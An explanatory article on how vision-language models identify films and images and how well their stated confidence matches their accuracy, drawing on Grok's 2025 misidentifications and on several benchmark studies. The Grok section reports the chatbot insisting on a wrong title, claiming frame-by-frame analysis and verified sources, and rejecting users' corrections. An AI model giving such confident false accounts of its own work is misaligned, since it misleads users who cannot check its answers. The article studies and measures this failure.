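# Stated Confidence in Visual Identification: Whether AI Models Say When They Do Not Recognise a Film or an Image

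## What it means for a model to know, guess or not know what an image shows

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and replies in text. People ask these models to identify what a picture shows, such as a bird, a building or the film a still comes from. Sometimes the model recognises the subject, sometimes it can make a fair guess, and sometimes it has no basis for an answer. The reply can read the same in all three cases. Researchers therefore study the confidence a model expresses as well as the answer it gives, because a person who cannot check the answer has little else to judge it by.

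### Grok's film misidentifications of 2025

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, where users can ask it questions under any post. On 5 July 2025 a user posted a GIF from *The Hunger Games: Mockingjay – Part 2*, in which mutant creatures drag a character to his death in a sewer. Someone asked Grok where the clip came from. Grok replied on 6 July that it was from *Aftersun*, a quiet 2022 drama about a father and daughter on holiday, and correctly named that film's director and star (reply reproduced in LatestLY, 2025).

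Users' corrections had little effect on Grok's answer. When one user supplied the right title, Grok answered that he was wrong and that *Mockingjay* was a Jennifer Lawrence film, according to CinemaBlend's *X’s Grok AI Misidentified A Hunger Games Scene For Aftersun* (2025). In a reply on 7 July, Grok claimed that a "frame by frame" analysis had picked out the actor Paul Mescal in a strobe-lit rave. In another, quoted by BroBible (2025), it claimed to have verified sources and called the identification "spot on". ComicBook.com's *Twitter AI Grok Can’t Correctly Identify Movies (And It’s a Problem)* recounts that when users posted other images and full clips from the same scene, Grok correctly named the *Hunger Games* sequel but still denied that they resembled the GIF. It accepted one user's correction, then went back to *Aftersun* when another user contradicted the first.

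One reply did withdraw *Aftersun*, but it identified the GIF as a cartoon meme instead. LatestLY's copy of that reply is dated 6 July, a day before several of the replies defending *Aftersun*, so Grok was giving different people different answers rather than abandoning the film at the end.

ComicBook.com suspects that Grok took the title from the poster's username, @ftersuns. Grok denied this when a user suggested it, but the denial does not settle the question, because a model's account of how it reached an answer is also generated text. The suspicion is plausible, since Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* (2025) describes Grok misidentifying a photograph of floods in Spain as Venice after taking words in the picture literally.

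The other incident came earlier, in February 2025, and involved an image from no known film. Musk had shared a post with the image, which showed masked men carrying axes, supposedly in a Birmingham hospital. When users asked Grok where the image came from, it gave different answers, including *The Strangers*, *The Purge* and *The Dark Knight Rises*, according to ComicBook.com. The article does not reproduce the replies, so it is unknown how they were worded or whether Grok hedged.

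The image's origin is better documented. Full Fact's *Image of masked men carrying axes is not a real photo* (2025) reports that Google detected SynthID, the invisible watermark it embeds in the output of its AI tools. The watermark shows that someone generated or modified the image with AI, but not which of the two. Full Fact could find no matching scene in *The Dark Knight Rises*, though it said someone might have adapted a film still. People made the same mistake as Grok. Soch Fact Check notes that many accounts on X called the picture a still from that film, and the news site The London Economic told readers it was a scene from a Batman film.

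Neither episode measures how often Grok is wrong, because users share its absurd answers and have no reason to share its correct ones. Asking again would have exposed the problem with the hospital image at once, but it would have falsely reassured a user asking about the GIF, because Grok kept returning to the same wrong title.

The second pattern also appears outside film questions and in models other than Grok. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's 312 replies about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport and found vastly different responses to similar prompts, sometimes within the same minute. When the German broadcaster DW asked Grok about an AI-generated picture of a burning aircraft hangar, Grok linked it to several incidents in several places. According to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon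 train attack*, Google's AI overviews identified a fake image of a stabbing on a British train as a promotional still from the television series *Trigger Point* in one search and as a police training exercise in another. In 2026 Full Fact found that two of Google's Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT all accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real one from the Artemis II mission.

### Naming a thing without a list to choose from

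In an identification task, the correct answer is the specific name of what an image shows. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 3,500 such questions. The answers include the film or series that a frame of animation comes from (*Your Name*), the name of a bird (Chestnut Shortwing) and the airline that a logo belongs to (EgyptAir). An answer that is too general counts as wrong, such as "dog" for a picture of a Bichon Frise.

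The test leaves out questions that need a second step, such as when the company behind a logo was founded. A model can get that question wrong because it did not recognise the logo or because it never learned the date, and the wrong answer does not show which. Asking only for the name rules out the second cause.

Asking a model to name the film without giving it options also removes most of the lucky guesses. Many tests of vision-language models are multiple-choice, including the widely used MMBench and MMMU-Pro. Suppose a model recognises 40 of 100 film stills and has no idea about the other 60. With four options per question, it would guess about 15 of the 60 correctly and score about 55. Without options, guessing would add almost nothing. Options also distort any study of confidence, because the model can assume that one of them is right. A user on X who asks about a GIF gives no options,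 and the picture may not come from a film at all.

A model can still name a film correctly by luck when it has no list of options to choose from. If it answers *Halloween* for every picture of a masked man with a knife, it will sometimes be right, and a reader who sees only the correct answers will think it recognised the film.

A single answer is not enough to tell whether a model knows what an image shows or is guessing. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question eight times. When between one and seven of the answers were right, they treated the model as having the knowledge and attributed its wrong answers to its reasoning, the text it writes before answering. They then took reasoning that had led to a wrong name and inserted an identifying visual detail (such as the keys that mark a painted figure as Saint Peter) just before the first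 wrong candidate. This raised the share of right answers by 13.3 percentage points over a rerun with nothing inserted, while a general description of the image raised it by 2.1 points.

That result supports the idea that a model can have knowledge it fails to use, and Grok's success with the full clips of the scene it had misnamed is consistent with this. But a threshold of one right answer in eight tries is generous, because a model wavering among a few famous candidates could reach it without recognising anything. The inference is much safer at six right answers. There is a wide range between knowing and not knowing, and a sensible reply from a model in that range would express its uncertainty.

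### The possible replies to one film still

A model might be shown a still from the sewer scene in *Mockingjay – Part 2* and asked which film it comes from. The replies below are invented, but each is a familiar type.

| Kind of reply | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare title | "*The Hunger Games: Mockingjay – Part 2*." | A name, with nothing about how likely it is to be right |
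| Title with a number | "*Mockingjay – Part 2*. Confidence: 80%." | A name and a claim about its chances |
| Hedged title | "This looks like it could be *Mockingjay – Part 2*." | A name and some doubt, of no stated size |
| List of candidates | "*Mockingjay – Part 2*, *The Descent* or *I Am Legend*." | A narrower search, with no commitment to one film |
| Vague description | "A tense scene in which creatures attack people in a tunnel." | Nothing that the picture did not already show |
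| Abstention | "I don't know which film this is." | That the model offers no name because it cannot tell |
| Refusal | "I can't identify people in images." | That a rule applies; whether the model knows is left open |

A title given with no indication of confidence is the hardest of these replies to interpret. The *Aftersun* reply was one, and it also named the film's director and star correctly, which made it look better informed than it was. Those details show that the model has facts about *Aftersun*, but they are not evidence that the clip comes from it.

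A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "possibly" or "this looks like". Two readers may take "could be" to mean different odds. A model may also add hedges routinely, to likely answers and wild guesses alike, in which case they don't help the user tell the two apart. A list of candidate films expresses doubt more usefully, because the user can look up each one. However, the model can then be credited with a correct answer if any film on the list is right.

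A vague description deserves some suspicion because it may be entirely true and can pass for an answer, even though the model has neither named what the image shows nor said that it doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues observed models resorting to this sort of reply with plants, answering "flower" when asked for the species.

An abstention is a reply that gives no name because the model says it does not know or cannot tell. A refusal withholds the name because of a rule, whether or not the model knows the name. A film still can prompt either response, since most stills show actors and some developers restrict the naming of real people. In *WorldVQA*, closed-source models refused so many questions about public figures that Zhou and colleagues left that category out of the overall results, because the refusals need not reflect missing knowledge. Counting each refusal as "does not know" would have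 made the most cautious developers' models appear to know the least.

### Confidence in the reply and uncertainty behind it

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives in its reply that its answer is right, either as a number or in words from a fixed scale. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), for instance, prompts a vision-language model to give its best guess and a score from 0% to 100%, and the sample reply ends with 80%. The model writes this number as text, just as it writes a film's title, and nothing in that process ensures that the number is accurate.

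Internal uncertainty is uncertainty that an observer estimates from the model's behaviour, or from the probabilities it assigns to its tokens (the pieces of text from which it builds a reply). For example, a model has low internal uncertainty if it names *Mockingjay – Part 2* in nine of ten separate attempts at the same still, and high internal uncertainty if the ten attempts produce five different films. Its stated confidence may not match, since it may write "95%" after each of the five films. Grok's answers about the hospital image loosely suggest high internal uncertainty. They are not clean repetitions of one question, because replies on X depend on who is asking and on what the thread already contains.

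A model with low internal uncertainty can still be wrong. A misleading cue that is present every time, as the username may have been, will repeatedly lead it to the same wrong title. Finding out whether its confidence deserves trust requires comparing that confidence with the correct answers.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. Suppose a model names the film in each of 100 stills and states 80% confidence each time. If about 80 of the titles are right, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident.

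Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model states 95% whenever it is right and 85% whenever it is wrong, its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high, but a user who learned the pattern could tell every right title from every wrong one. Conversely, a model that gets 40 of 100 stills right and states 40% every time has perfect calibration overall but no discrimination, so its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which titles to believe.

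Both are properties of a collection of answers, so a single reply cannot be well or badly calibrated. A model that states 90% confidence and is wrong may still be well calibrated, because about ten in every hundred such answers should be wrong. The *Aftersun* replies were wrong and expressed no doubt, which is a serious failure on that clip but little evidence about Grok's confidence in general.

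To trust a model's stated confidence when it names the film in a still, a person needs to know whether about nine in ten titles given at "90%" are right, and whether the number is at least higher for right titles than for wrong ones. Most people never ask for a number, so it matters as much whether the model uses hedged wording such as "this looks like" more often when it is in fact unsure. Researchers have studied hedging mostly with questions that contain no image, and their findings may not carry over to pictures. A test's scoring also matters, because giving no credit for "I don't know" rewards a model for guessing every time, while giving too much rewards it for not naming films it could have named.

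## How a model names a film or an object, and where it fails

A model can give a wrong film title because the frame shows nothing distinctive, because the model misreads the frame, because it never learned the film, or because it learned the film but fails to connect it with the frame. The user sees a title in every case. The cause matters for stated confidence because a model can report uncertainty only if its processing contains some trace of it.

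### From pixels to a name

Many vision-language models consist of a vision encoder joined to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that captures shapes, textures and parts of objects. A small network called an adapter converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The converted vectors then pass through the language model's layers alongside the user's question. Developers of "native" models instead train one model on pictures and text together from the start.

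A model matches a picture to an entity (the field's word for a specific film, person, building or species) by gradually combining the visual vectors, across its layers, into an internal pattern that stands for that entity. It does not search a stored collection of film stills. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, looked for the layer where this pattern appears. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict which of 50 kinds of object an image showed.

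In three models of the LLaVA family, which add an adapter to an existing language model with fairly little further training, the probes did badly on the early layers and improved sharply only in the middle to late ones. The probes did well at every layer in Gemma 3 12B, a native multimodal model, and in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which had far more training on images than the LLaVA models. The experiment used ordinary object categories. Telling one film from another is a much finer distinction, and the results don't show whether, or at which layer, a pattern for a single film forms.

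In the last step, the language model writes a title token by token, picking each token according to the probabilities it has computed. Nothing in this step checks whether the earlier steps found a good match. Even if no film fits the picture well, one title is still more probable than the others, and the model will usually give it when a prompt asks for a title.

### Four kinds of failure

The sewer scene from *Mockingjay – Part 2* can illustrate all four kinds of failure. Evidence is missing when the frame shows only dark water and a brick wall, which could come from dozens of films. Misperception occurs when the creatures are visible but the model mistakes them for a crowd of dancers. An entity is unlearned when the film came out after the model's training, or is so obscure that training left no usable trace of it. Access fails when the model names the film from other frames and can answer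 questions about it by title, but doesn't recognise it from this frame.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Whether a frame holds enough evidence depends partly on the viewer, since someone who knows the film well may recognise a stretch of tunnel that most people could not place. "Learned" is also ambiguous, because a model may have read a great deal about a film, including its plot and cast, without having learned what it looks like. Such a model would answer questions about the film well but fail to identify stills from it.

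### Naming 100 films from single frames

In *DIS-CO*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether AI models could name films, to find out whether developers had trained the models on copyrighted films. They reasoned that a model that can name a film from an unremarkable frame was probably trained on that film. Their dataset, MovieTection, covers 100 films, most of them box-office hits. Each film has 100 "main" frames, which typically show key characters, and 40 "neutral" frames of landscapes, objects or minor characters. Half of the films date from 2022 or earlier, and the other half came out after October 2023, too late to be in the tested models' training data.

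The prompt said that the image was a frame from a movie and asked the model to name the movie. It specified that the guess "must be only the movie name" and included no option to abstain. The table shows the share of frames for which each of the four large models gave the right title.

| Model | Older films, main frames | Older films, neutral frames | Newer films, main frames | Newer films, neutral frames |
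|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 33.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.9% | 20.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 40.4% | 17.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 37.7% | 17.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Each model's score on older films fell by about half when the key characters were not shown. Scores fell almost to zero on films the models had not been exposed to, even when the key characters were in view.

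A film's fame also affected how often models named it correctly. GPT-4o named *Frozen* from nearly 90% of its frames, and among films with similar audience ratings, the large models did better on those that had earned more at the box office. A user who sees a model identify a few blockbusters learns little about how well it will identify a small independent film such as *Aftersun*.

Some films can be identified from a written description of a single frame. Duarte and colleagues had a small model describe every frame in a paragraph, then asked the large models to name the film from the description alone. GPT-4o named the film for 19.7% of main frames and 12.8% of neutral frames from older films. The gap between these figures and its scores on the frames themselves comes from visual detail that the descriptions left out.

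Ten people also took part, on a set of 200 frames. They named the film from neutral frames 19% of the time when they had seen it and 2.3% of the time when they had not. GPT-4o scored higher, at 33.8%, but on a different set of frames, and seeing a film once years ago is very different from whatever exposure a model gets in training. Duarte and colleagues take the 2.3% as a sign that the models succeed because they were trained on the films, not because they infer the answer. This is a fairly weak control, because a person who has not seen a film may have seen one trailer for it, while a model may have been trained on many of the stills, posters and clips on the web. For the present question, the source of the exposure matters less than whether the model needed any, and it did.

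Having information about a film was not enough for GPT-4o to identify its frames reliably. The model had information about 20 of the 50 newer films, because the studios had announced them before its training data ended. It could describe the director, cast and expected plot of *Aquaman and the Lost Kingdom*, yet it named that film from only 2% of its frames. It scored zero for 16 of the 20 films, including *Inside Out 2* and *Deadpool & Wolverine*, sequels whose main characters it could have learned from earlier films. A frame from such a sequel probably leads the model to name an earlier film in the series, which would be wrong but seem well supported.

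Exposure to a film during training can quickly fix this. When Duarte and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2-VL 7B on frames from *IF*, a 2024 film it could not have seen, it began to identify the film accurately after about 1,500 frames. A newer commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 7.8% on the newer films, compared with about 1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It still could not identify most of them, but accuracy on *Bob Marley: One Love* rose from 10% to 69%.

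All the models in the table date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. A model trained in 2026 may recognise films from 2024. The sharp drop at the edge of the training data is more likely to persist, because some films will always be too recent to be in that data, and a model answering from memory alone cannot recognise them.

About 99 in 100 of GPT-4o's replies on newer films failed to give the right title, but the experiment did not measure confidence. The prompt demanded a title, so the results do not show whether GPT-4o would have said "I don't know" if allowed. Duarte and colleagues tried one other format, in which GPT-4o chose from four films. It picked the right film for 41% of the neutral frames from newer films, against 0.2% when it had to produce the title itself. Chance would give 25%, and the model could presumably do better by ruling out films it knew.

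### Newer film tests

Most later work on films has tested models on something other than the title. Bretti, Mettes and van Noord (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Movie Buffs?*, gave four open models 8,687 clips from 1,398 films and multiple-choice questions on the director, genre, budget and country of production. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their scores do not show how well the best systems of 2026 perform.

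When asked about a film's director from a clip alone, the models scored between 10.7 and 22.6 (an F1 score out of 100, which balances missed answers against false ones). When the prompt also stated the film's title, the scores rose to between 25.0 and 38.9. The models evidently contained some information about directors that they retrieved only when given the title. Scores were low even with the title, so the models lacked much of the information they needed.

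Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?*, have models judge whether claims about a film are true, which a model could do without being able to name the film. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) uses title prediction to gauge how far a model has memorised each film. In that paper's main test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.3% from 256 frames and 61.1% from the full video with sound. A single still contains even less information, which may explain some of the titles a model misses.

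### Sorting the errors one by one

When a model gives a wrong title, the answer alone doesn't show why, so researchers have to ask the model more questions. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for this. They paired pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals with factual questions, such as where an insect is native. They first discarded every question that any of their four models could answer from a blank white picture. They then put each remaining item through the following checks.

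1. *Does the model recognise the thing?* The researchers ask "Is the plant in the image [name]?" once with the true name and three times with other names of the same broad type. The model passes only if it says yes to the true name and no to the other three. Otherwise they record an unknown entity.
2. *Can damage to the picture destroy recognition?* For pictures that pass, the researchers add blur, noise, compression and loss of resolution in increasing amounts. If recognition fails at some point, they keep the first picture at which it failed as an example of missing visual evidence.
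3. *Does the model answer the original question?* If it does, the item is a success.
4. *Does naming the thing help?* If the answer was wrong, they repeat the question with the name in it. A right answer now means the model had the fact but could not recall it from the picture. Another wrong answer means an unknown fact.

One of their examples shows Mukden Palace in the Chinese city of Shenyang. The model placed it in Beijing, and when asked whether it was Mukden Palace, it replied that it was the Forbidden City. The model made its error in identifying the building, before it needed to recall any facts about it.

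The ranges below cover the four models, which are all open and have 7 to 12 billion parameters. They leave out the damaged pictures because the researchers decided how many of those to make.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised, but fact recalled only once the name is given | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
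| Recognised, but fact unknown even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Right answer | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

These figures suggest recognition is the smaller problem, but Min and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite. They tested four larger or more recent models, which reason in writing before they answer, on 1,257 questions about things shown in pictures. They then had a language model read the reasoning behind each wrong answer. In 76.3% of the errors, the tested model had mistaken the thing in the picture for something else.

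The two studies use different models and questions, but much of their disagreement probably comes from what each counts as recognition. Answering yes to "Is this a pale tussock moth?" and no to three other insects is far easier than producing the name unprompted. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their yes-or-no check with too coarse an idea of the thing to answer a question about it. Min and colleagues looked at the name the model itself settled on, which is closer to what a user asks for when they post a film still. Their figure is therefore the better guide to naming, and the share of unknown entities in the table is best read as a lower bound.

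Neither study establishes how many naming errors occur because a model fails to access what it has learned. When Min and colleagues replaced the picture with the thing's name, the models answered correctly in 84.9% of the misrecognised cases. This proves that the models had learned the relevant facts under that name, but not that they had learned what the thing looks like. Similarly, GPT-4o had learned about the *Aquaman* sequel, but that didn't mean it could recognise a frame from it.

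### Why something known can stay out of reach

In the best-understood failure of access, a model correctly names the subject of a picture but fails to recall facts about it that it can recall when given the name in text. Venhoff and colleagues asked 14 vision-language models factual questions about the subjects of pictures, keeping only the pictures whose subject the model had named correctly. They then put the same questions in text, with the name supplied, to the language model each system was built on (or, for a natively multimodal model, to the same model without the picture). Eleven of the 14 did worse from pictures. LLaVA-MORE 8B answered 23% of the questions correctly from pictures, while its underlying language model answered 41% correctly from names. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, which scored 73% from pictures and 77% from names, and two Gemma 3 models had no gap.

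Their explanation is based on the order of the layers. Earlier research on text-only models had found that the early layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's name. If the question contains "Perito Moreno Glacier", those layers can retrieve "Argentina". When the LLaVA models are given a photograph instead of the name, the pattern for the glacier forms only in the middle or late layers, after the layers that would have retrieved the country. A model runs through its layers once, in order, for each token it writes, so it cannot pass the pattern back to the earlier layers.

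To test this, Venhoff and colleagues took questions that three LLaVA models had got wrong and their underlying language models had got right. They copied the early-layer outputs from the language model's run into the vision-language model's run. On average, this recovered the correct answer to 35% of these questions, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. The result supports the account, although the method did not recover most of the answers.

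A model can also avoid this problem by writing before it answers, because once the name is written, its early layers can process it like any other text. Venhoff and colleagues asked the models to describe the picture and identify its subject before answering. Pixtral 12B's score rose from 36% to 48%, which closed the gap with its text-only counterpart. The score of the smallest LLaVA model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, fell by one point, partly because its replies became less orderly.

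All of this happens after the model has identified what it is looking at, which explains how a model could recognise a film and then get the director wrong. Grok's *Aftersun* reply made the opposite mistake, naming the wrong film but giving the right director for that film.

Min and colleagues' experiment with inserted visual details suggested that a model can also fail to retrieve the name itself. One of their examples is an aerial view of a university campus. In one attempt the model noted red-brick buildings, lawns and a white domed stadium, but did not identify the stadium. It decided that these features suggested the American Midwest and answered Northern Iowa. In another attempt it identified the dome as the Carrier Dome and correctly answered Syracuse University.

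The model could partly recover from a wrong first guess. When Min and colleagues inserted an identifying detail after the model had proposed a wrong name, accuracy still rose by 7.2 percentage points. A general description inserted at the same place did not help (−0.7 points). A longer description of the picture is therefore no sign of a better identification. A reply that describes the lighting, costumes and mood before giving a title may look careful but contain no detail that singles out the film.

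These experiments give the model more help than it would have in ordinary use. A language model that had the right answer proposed the details, and the researchers kept only those that let another model name the thing without seeing the picture. The gains therefore measure how much the right detail helps, but not how often the model can find one unaided. When Min and colleagues trained two small models with a reward for mentioning such details, average accuracy on three naming tests, including *WorldVQA*, rose by only about 2 points.

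The training did make the larger of the two models more consistent, which helps users who ask only once. Out of 2,264 pictures, the number it named correctly in all eight attempts rose from 693 to 794.

### Which failures a model could notice

Wrong names are rarely far from the right answer. Venhoff and colleagues discarded about 24% of their pictures for Pixtral 12B because the model did not give the expected name, and they read through 100 of these cases. Some answers were right but worded differently from the answer key, such as "6 Foto Art Festival" for "FotoArtFestival". Some were imprecise, such as Jackson County for the Wisconsin community of City Point. Others named something similar, such as RMS *Mauretania* for the liner SS *Monterey*. Entirely wrong answers were rare. One was "European Union" for a picture of a hotel, apparently because an EU flag hung on the building.

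The audit gives no count for each type, and its remarks on how common the differences in wording were contradict each other. Near misses are the troublesome type for confidence. A model that mistakes one ocean liner for another has real evidence for its answer in the shape, the funnels and the period, and most of what it has perceived is correct.

The models do contain some information about an impending failure. Vo and colleagues trained probes on activations from after the model had processed the picture and the question but before it wrote anything. They scored the probes by PR-AUC, on which 100 is perfect and the chance level depends on how common each outcome is. The best type of probe averaged 86.7 at predicting whether the model would pass the recognition check, compared with 77.2 for the probability the model assigned to its own answer and 74.5 for chance. The picture's representation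 thus holds more information about recognition than the answer's probability does, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it writes "I'm 80% sure".

Missing evidence should be the easiest failure to notice, because the picture itself shows no face, lettering or distinctive building. Vo and colleagues' probes distinguished damaged pictures from unknown entities almost perfectly, scoring 97.0 against a chance level of 31.4. But every picture in one group had artificial damage and none in the other did, so a probe could do well just by detecting blur or noise. Such a probe would miss a sharp, well-lit frame of an ordinary corridor, which also lacks identifying evidence.

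A model can detect that a film is unfamiliar when the frame resembles nothing it has learned. The recognition probes suggest that some signal of this kind exists. The signal will tend to fail when the film resembles one the model has learned, as sequels, remakes and films shot in a familiar style often do. The model cannot compare the frame with a film it never learned, and the similar film may fit the frame fairly well.

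Misperception is the hardest error to catch in a single attempt, since everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. A second attempt can help if the model doesn't repeat the error. On a physics question from Min and colleagues' tests, the untrained model judged two magnets to be the same size when one was visibly larger, but it still answered correctly in three of eight attempts. A reader would need to compare the replies to notice the disagreement, because any one of the wrong replies, read alone, is a confident argument about identical magnets.

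When a model has a film's name stored but fails to retrieve it, it could detect that no name fits well, but it has little means of detecting that the right one is stored. Even for facts about things the models had recognised, Vo and colleagues' best type of probe barely separated facts the model could recall once it had the name from facts it lacked altogether (53.5, where chance was 49.8). "I don't know" would then be an honest account of that attempt, though the model might still name the film from the next frame.

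## Ways to ask a model how sure it is

A model that names a film doesn't normally say how confident it is, so someone has to ask or infer it from the model's behaviour. The table applies eight methods to the still from the sewer scene in *Mockingjay – Part 2*. The replies and scores are invented.

| Method | What the user asks | What comes back | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the same reply | "Which film is this? Give your confidence from 0 to 100." | "*Mockingjay – Part 2*, 85" | A few extra words |
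| Number in a second turn | After the title: "How confident are you in that answer?" | "80" | A second request |
| Fixed scale of words | "Add one phrase, from 'almost certain' to 'almost no chance'." | "Likely" | A few words, and a rule for turning phrases into numbers |
| Probability that a proposed answer is true | "Proposed answer: *Mockingjay – Part 2*. True or false?" | A probability of 0.72 on "True" | A second request, and token probabilities or many repeats |
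| Several candidates | "List four possible films with a probability for each." | "*Mockingjay – Part 2* 60%, *The Descent* 20%…" | A longer reply |
| Agreement among samples | "Which film is this?", ten times in separate conversations | The same film in five of ten | Ten requests, and the work of matching titles |
| Token probabilities | "Which film is this?" | 0.77, averaged over the title's tokens | No extra request, but access that many companies withhold |
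| Separate scores for seeing and reasoning | "Describe the picture and rate your description", then "Name the film and rate your answer" | 90 for the description, 55 for the title | Two requests and a long description |

Sample agreement and token probabilities estimate internal uncertainty, while most of the other methods produce stated confidence. The true-or-false question falls between the two, because the model states a verdict but the score comes from the probability it assigns to that verdict.

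### Where the methods came from

Researchers developed most of these methods on text-only language models. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether a proposed answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as a measure of its confidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) studied confidence that a model writes out in its reply. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether commercial chatbots could do this from a prompt alone. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared further prompting techniques and found that chatbots were consistently overconfident.

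Tian and colleagues asked five chatbots 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The table shows GPT-3.5's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect. They mention squaring the gaps in their definition, so it is safest to compare these figures only with each other.

| Method | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
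|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four candidates, same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Word scale, values from a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Word scale, values from measured accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |

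Asking for the confidence number in the same reply as the answer worked better on all three datasets than asking for it afterwards. Asking for four candidate answers worked better still. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first.

Neither result fully held for pictures. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* compared the methods on maths, games, science and algorithm problems shown as images. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, asking for several candidates gave a slightly worse ECE than asking for one answer and a confidence number (0.447 against 0.431), while asking in a second turn improved it to 0.402. Having the model first rate its own description of the picture gave the best ECE, 0.365. Some of those problems have only two or three possible answers, so listing candidates adds little. It may help more with film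 stills, which have thousands of possible answers, but this is a guess.

The two rows for the word scale come from the same kind of reply. Tian and colleagues first gave each phrase the value that 123 people had assigned it in a social media survey, and then the share of answers that were right when the model used that phrase on a separate set of questions. The second method cut the ECE on the science questions from 0.166 to 0.064. The phrases therefore held usable information that their everyday meanings did not convey, but a user who reads "likely" has only the everyday meaning.

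### Few numbers, and sometimes none

Models may use very little of a scale from 0 to 100, even though it allows finer distinctions than a handful of phrases. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on a text-only sentiment test and gave exactly 95% in more than half of its replies. Similarly, Moonshot AI's *Introducing WorldVQA* reports that most models' confidence scores fell between 90 and 100 on WorldVQA's naming questions.

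When a model uses only a few confidence values, a user who wants to keep only the answers above some threshold has few thresholds to choose from. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* gives an example in which rejecting 23.6% of the answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% meant rejecting 39.7%, because the model had used no value in between. The same paper also tests averaging the values the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model writes "95" but had a 60% chance of writing "95" and a 40% chance of writing "70", the weighted score is 85. Two answers that both say "95" can therefore receive different scores. The weighting added 2.3 points to a measure of how well confidence ranks answers.

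Models asked for a numeric confidence score sometimes reply without one. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) asked vision-language models in a second turn for a score from 0 to 100 and added "Respond with the number only." Between 4% and 11% of the replies still lacked a number, typically because the model wrote something like "somewhat confident", and the paper excluded these replies from its analysis of stated confidence. If models use such phrases more often when they are unsure, excluding these replies removes some of the most informative cases.

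Smaller models can be much less likely to give a usable confidence number. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) tested three prompts on 20 clear pictures per model setting before choosing a prompt, but the share of answers with a usable number still ranged from 64% to 100%. Comparisons of stated confidence should report this share, because a model that rarely gives a number may look well calibrated when it does.

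### The probabilities behind a title

Token probabilities avoid the problem of missing numbers, but researchers still have to combine them into one score. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a title probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. *Bigger or Cheaper?* takes the ordinary average, which is 0.80. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, take the geometric mean, here the cube root of the product, which is 0.77. The product itself, 0.45, is the probability that the model writes exactly this title.

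Averaging the token probabilities makes the answer look more certain than it is. Nearly all the doubt in this example is in the first token, where the model chose between films. After the start of "Mockingjay", the remaining tokens are almost certain, and each one raises the average. *Bigger or Cheaper?* calculates the score from the answer alone, because a reply that ends with "Confidence: 90" would otherwise mix the probabilities of those digits into a score meant to be independent of them.

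Token probabilities and stated numbers can differ widely. *ViTaB-A* (2026), a test of tracing answers back to their place in a table, recorded both for four open models. When the table was an image, stated confidence averaged 81% and internal confidence, measured from token probabilities, averaged 71%. When the same kind of table was given as text, stated confidence was lower than internal confidence (65% against 74% in one text format). Molmo2's stated confidence on the images was 96%, while its internal confidence was 46%. Such a gap does not show which figure is more accurate, but *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found that, in two very small models, token probabilities detected errors that stated numbers missed.

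Developers of closed models often do not release token probabilities, so researchers have to use substitutes, as Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) did in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*. Ordinary chatbot users cannot see these probabilities either.

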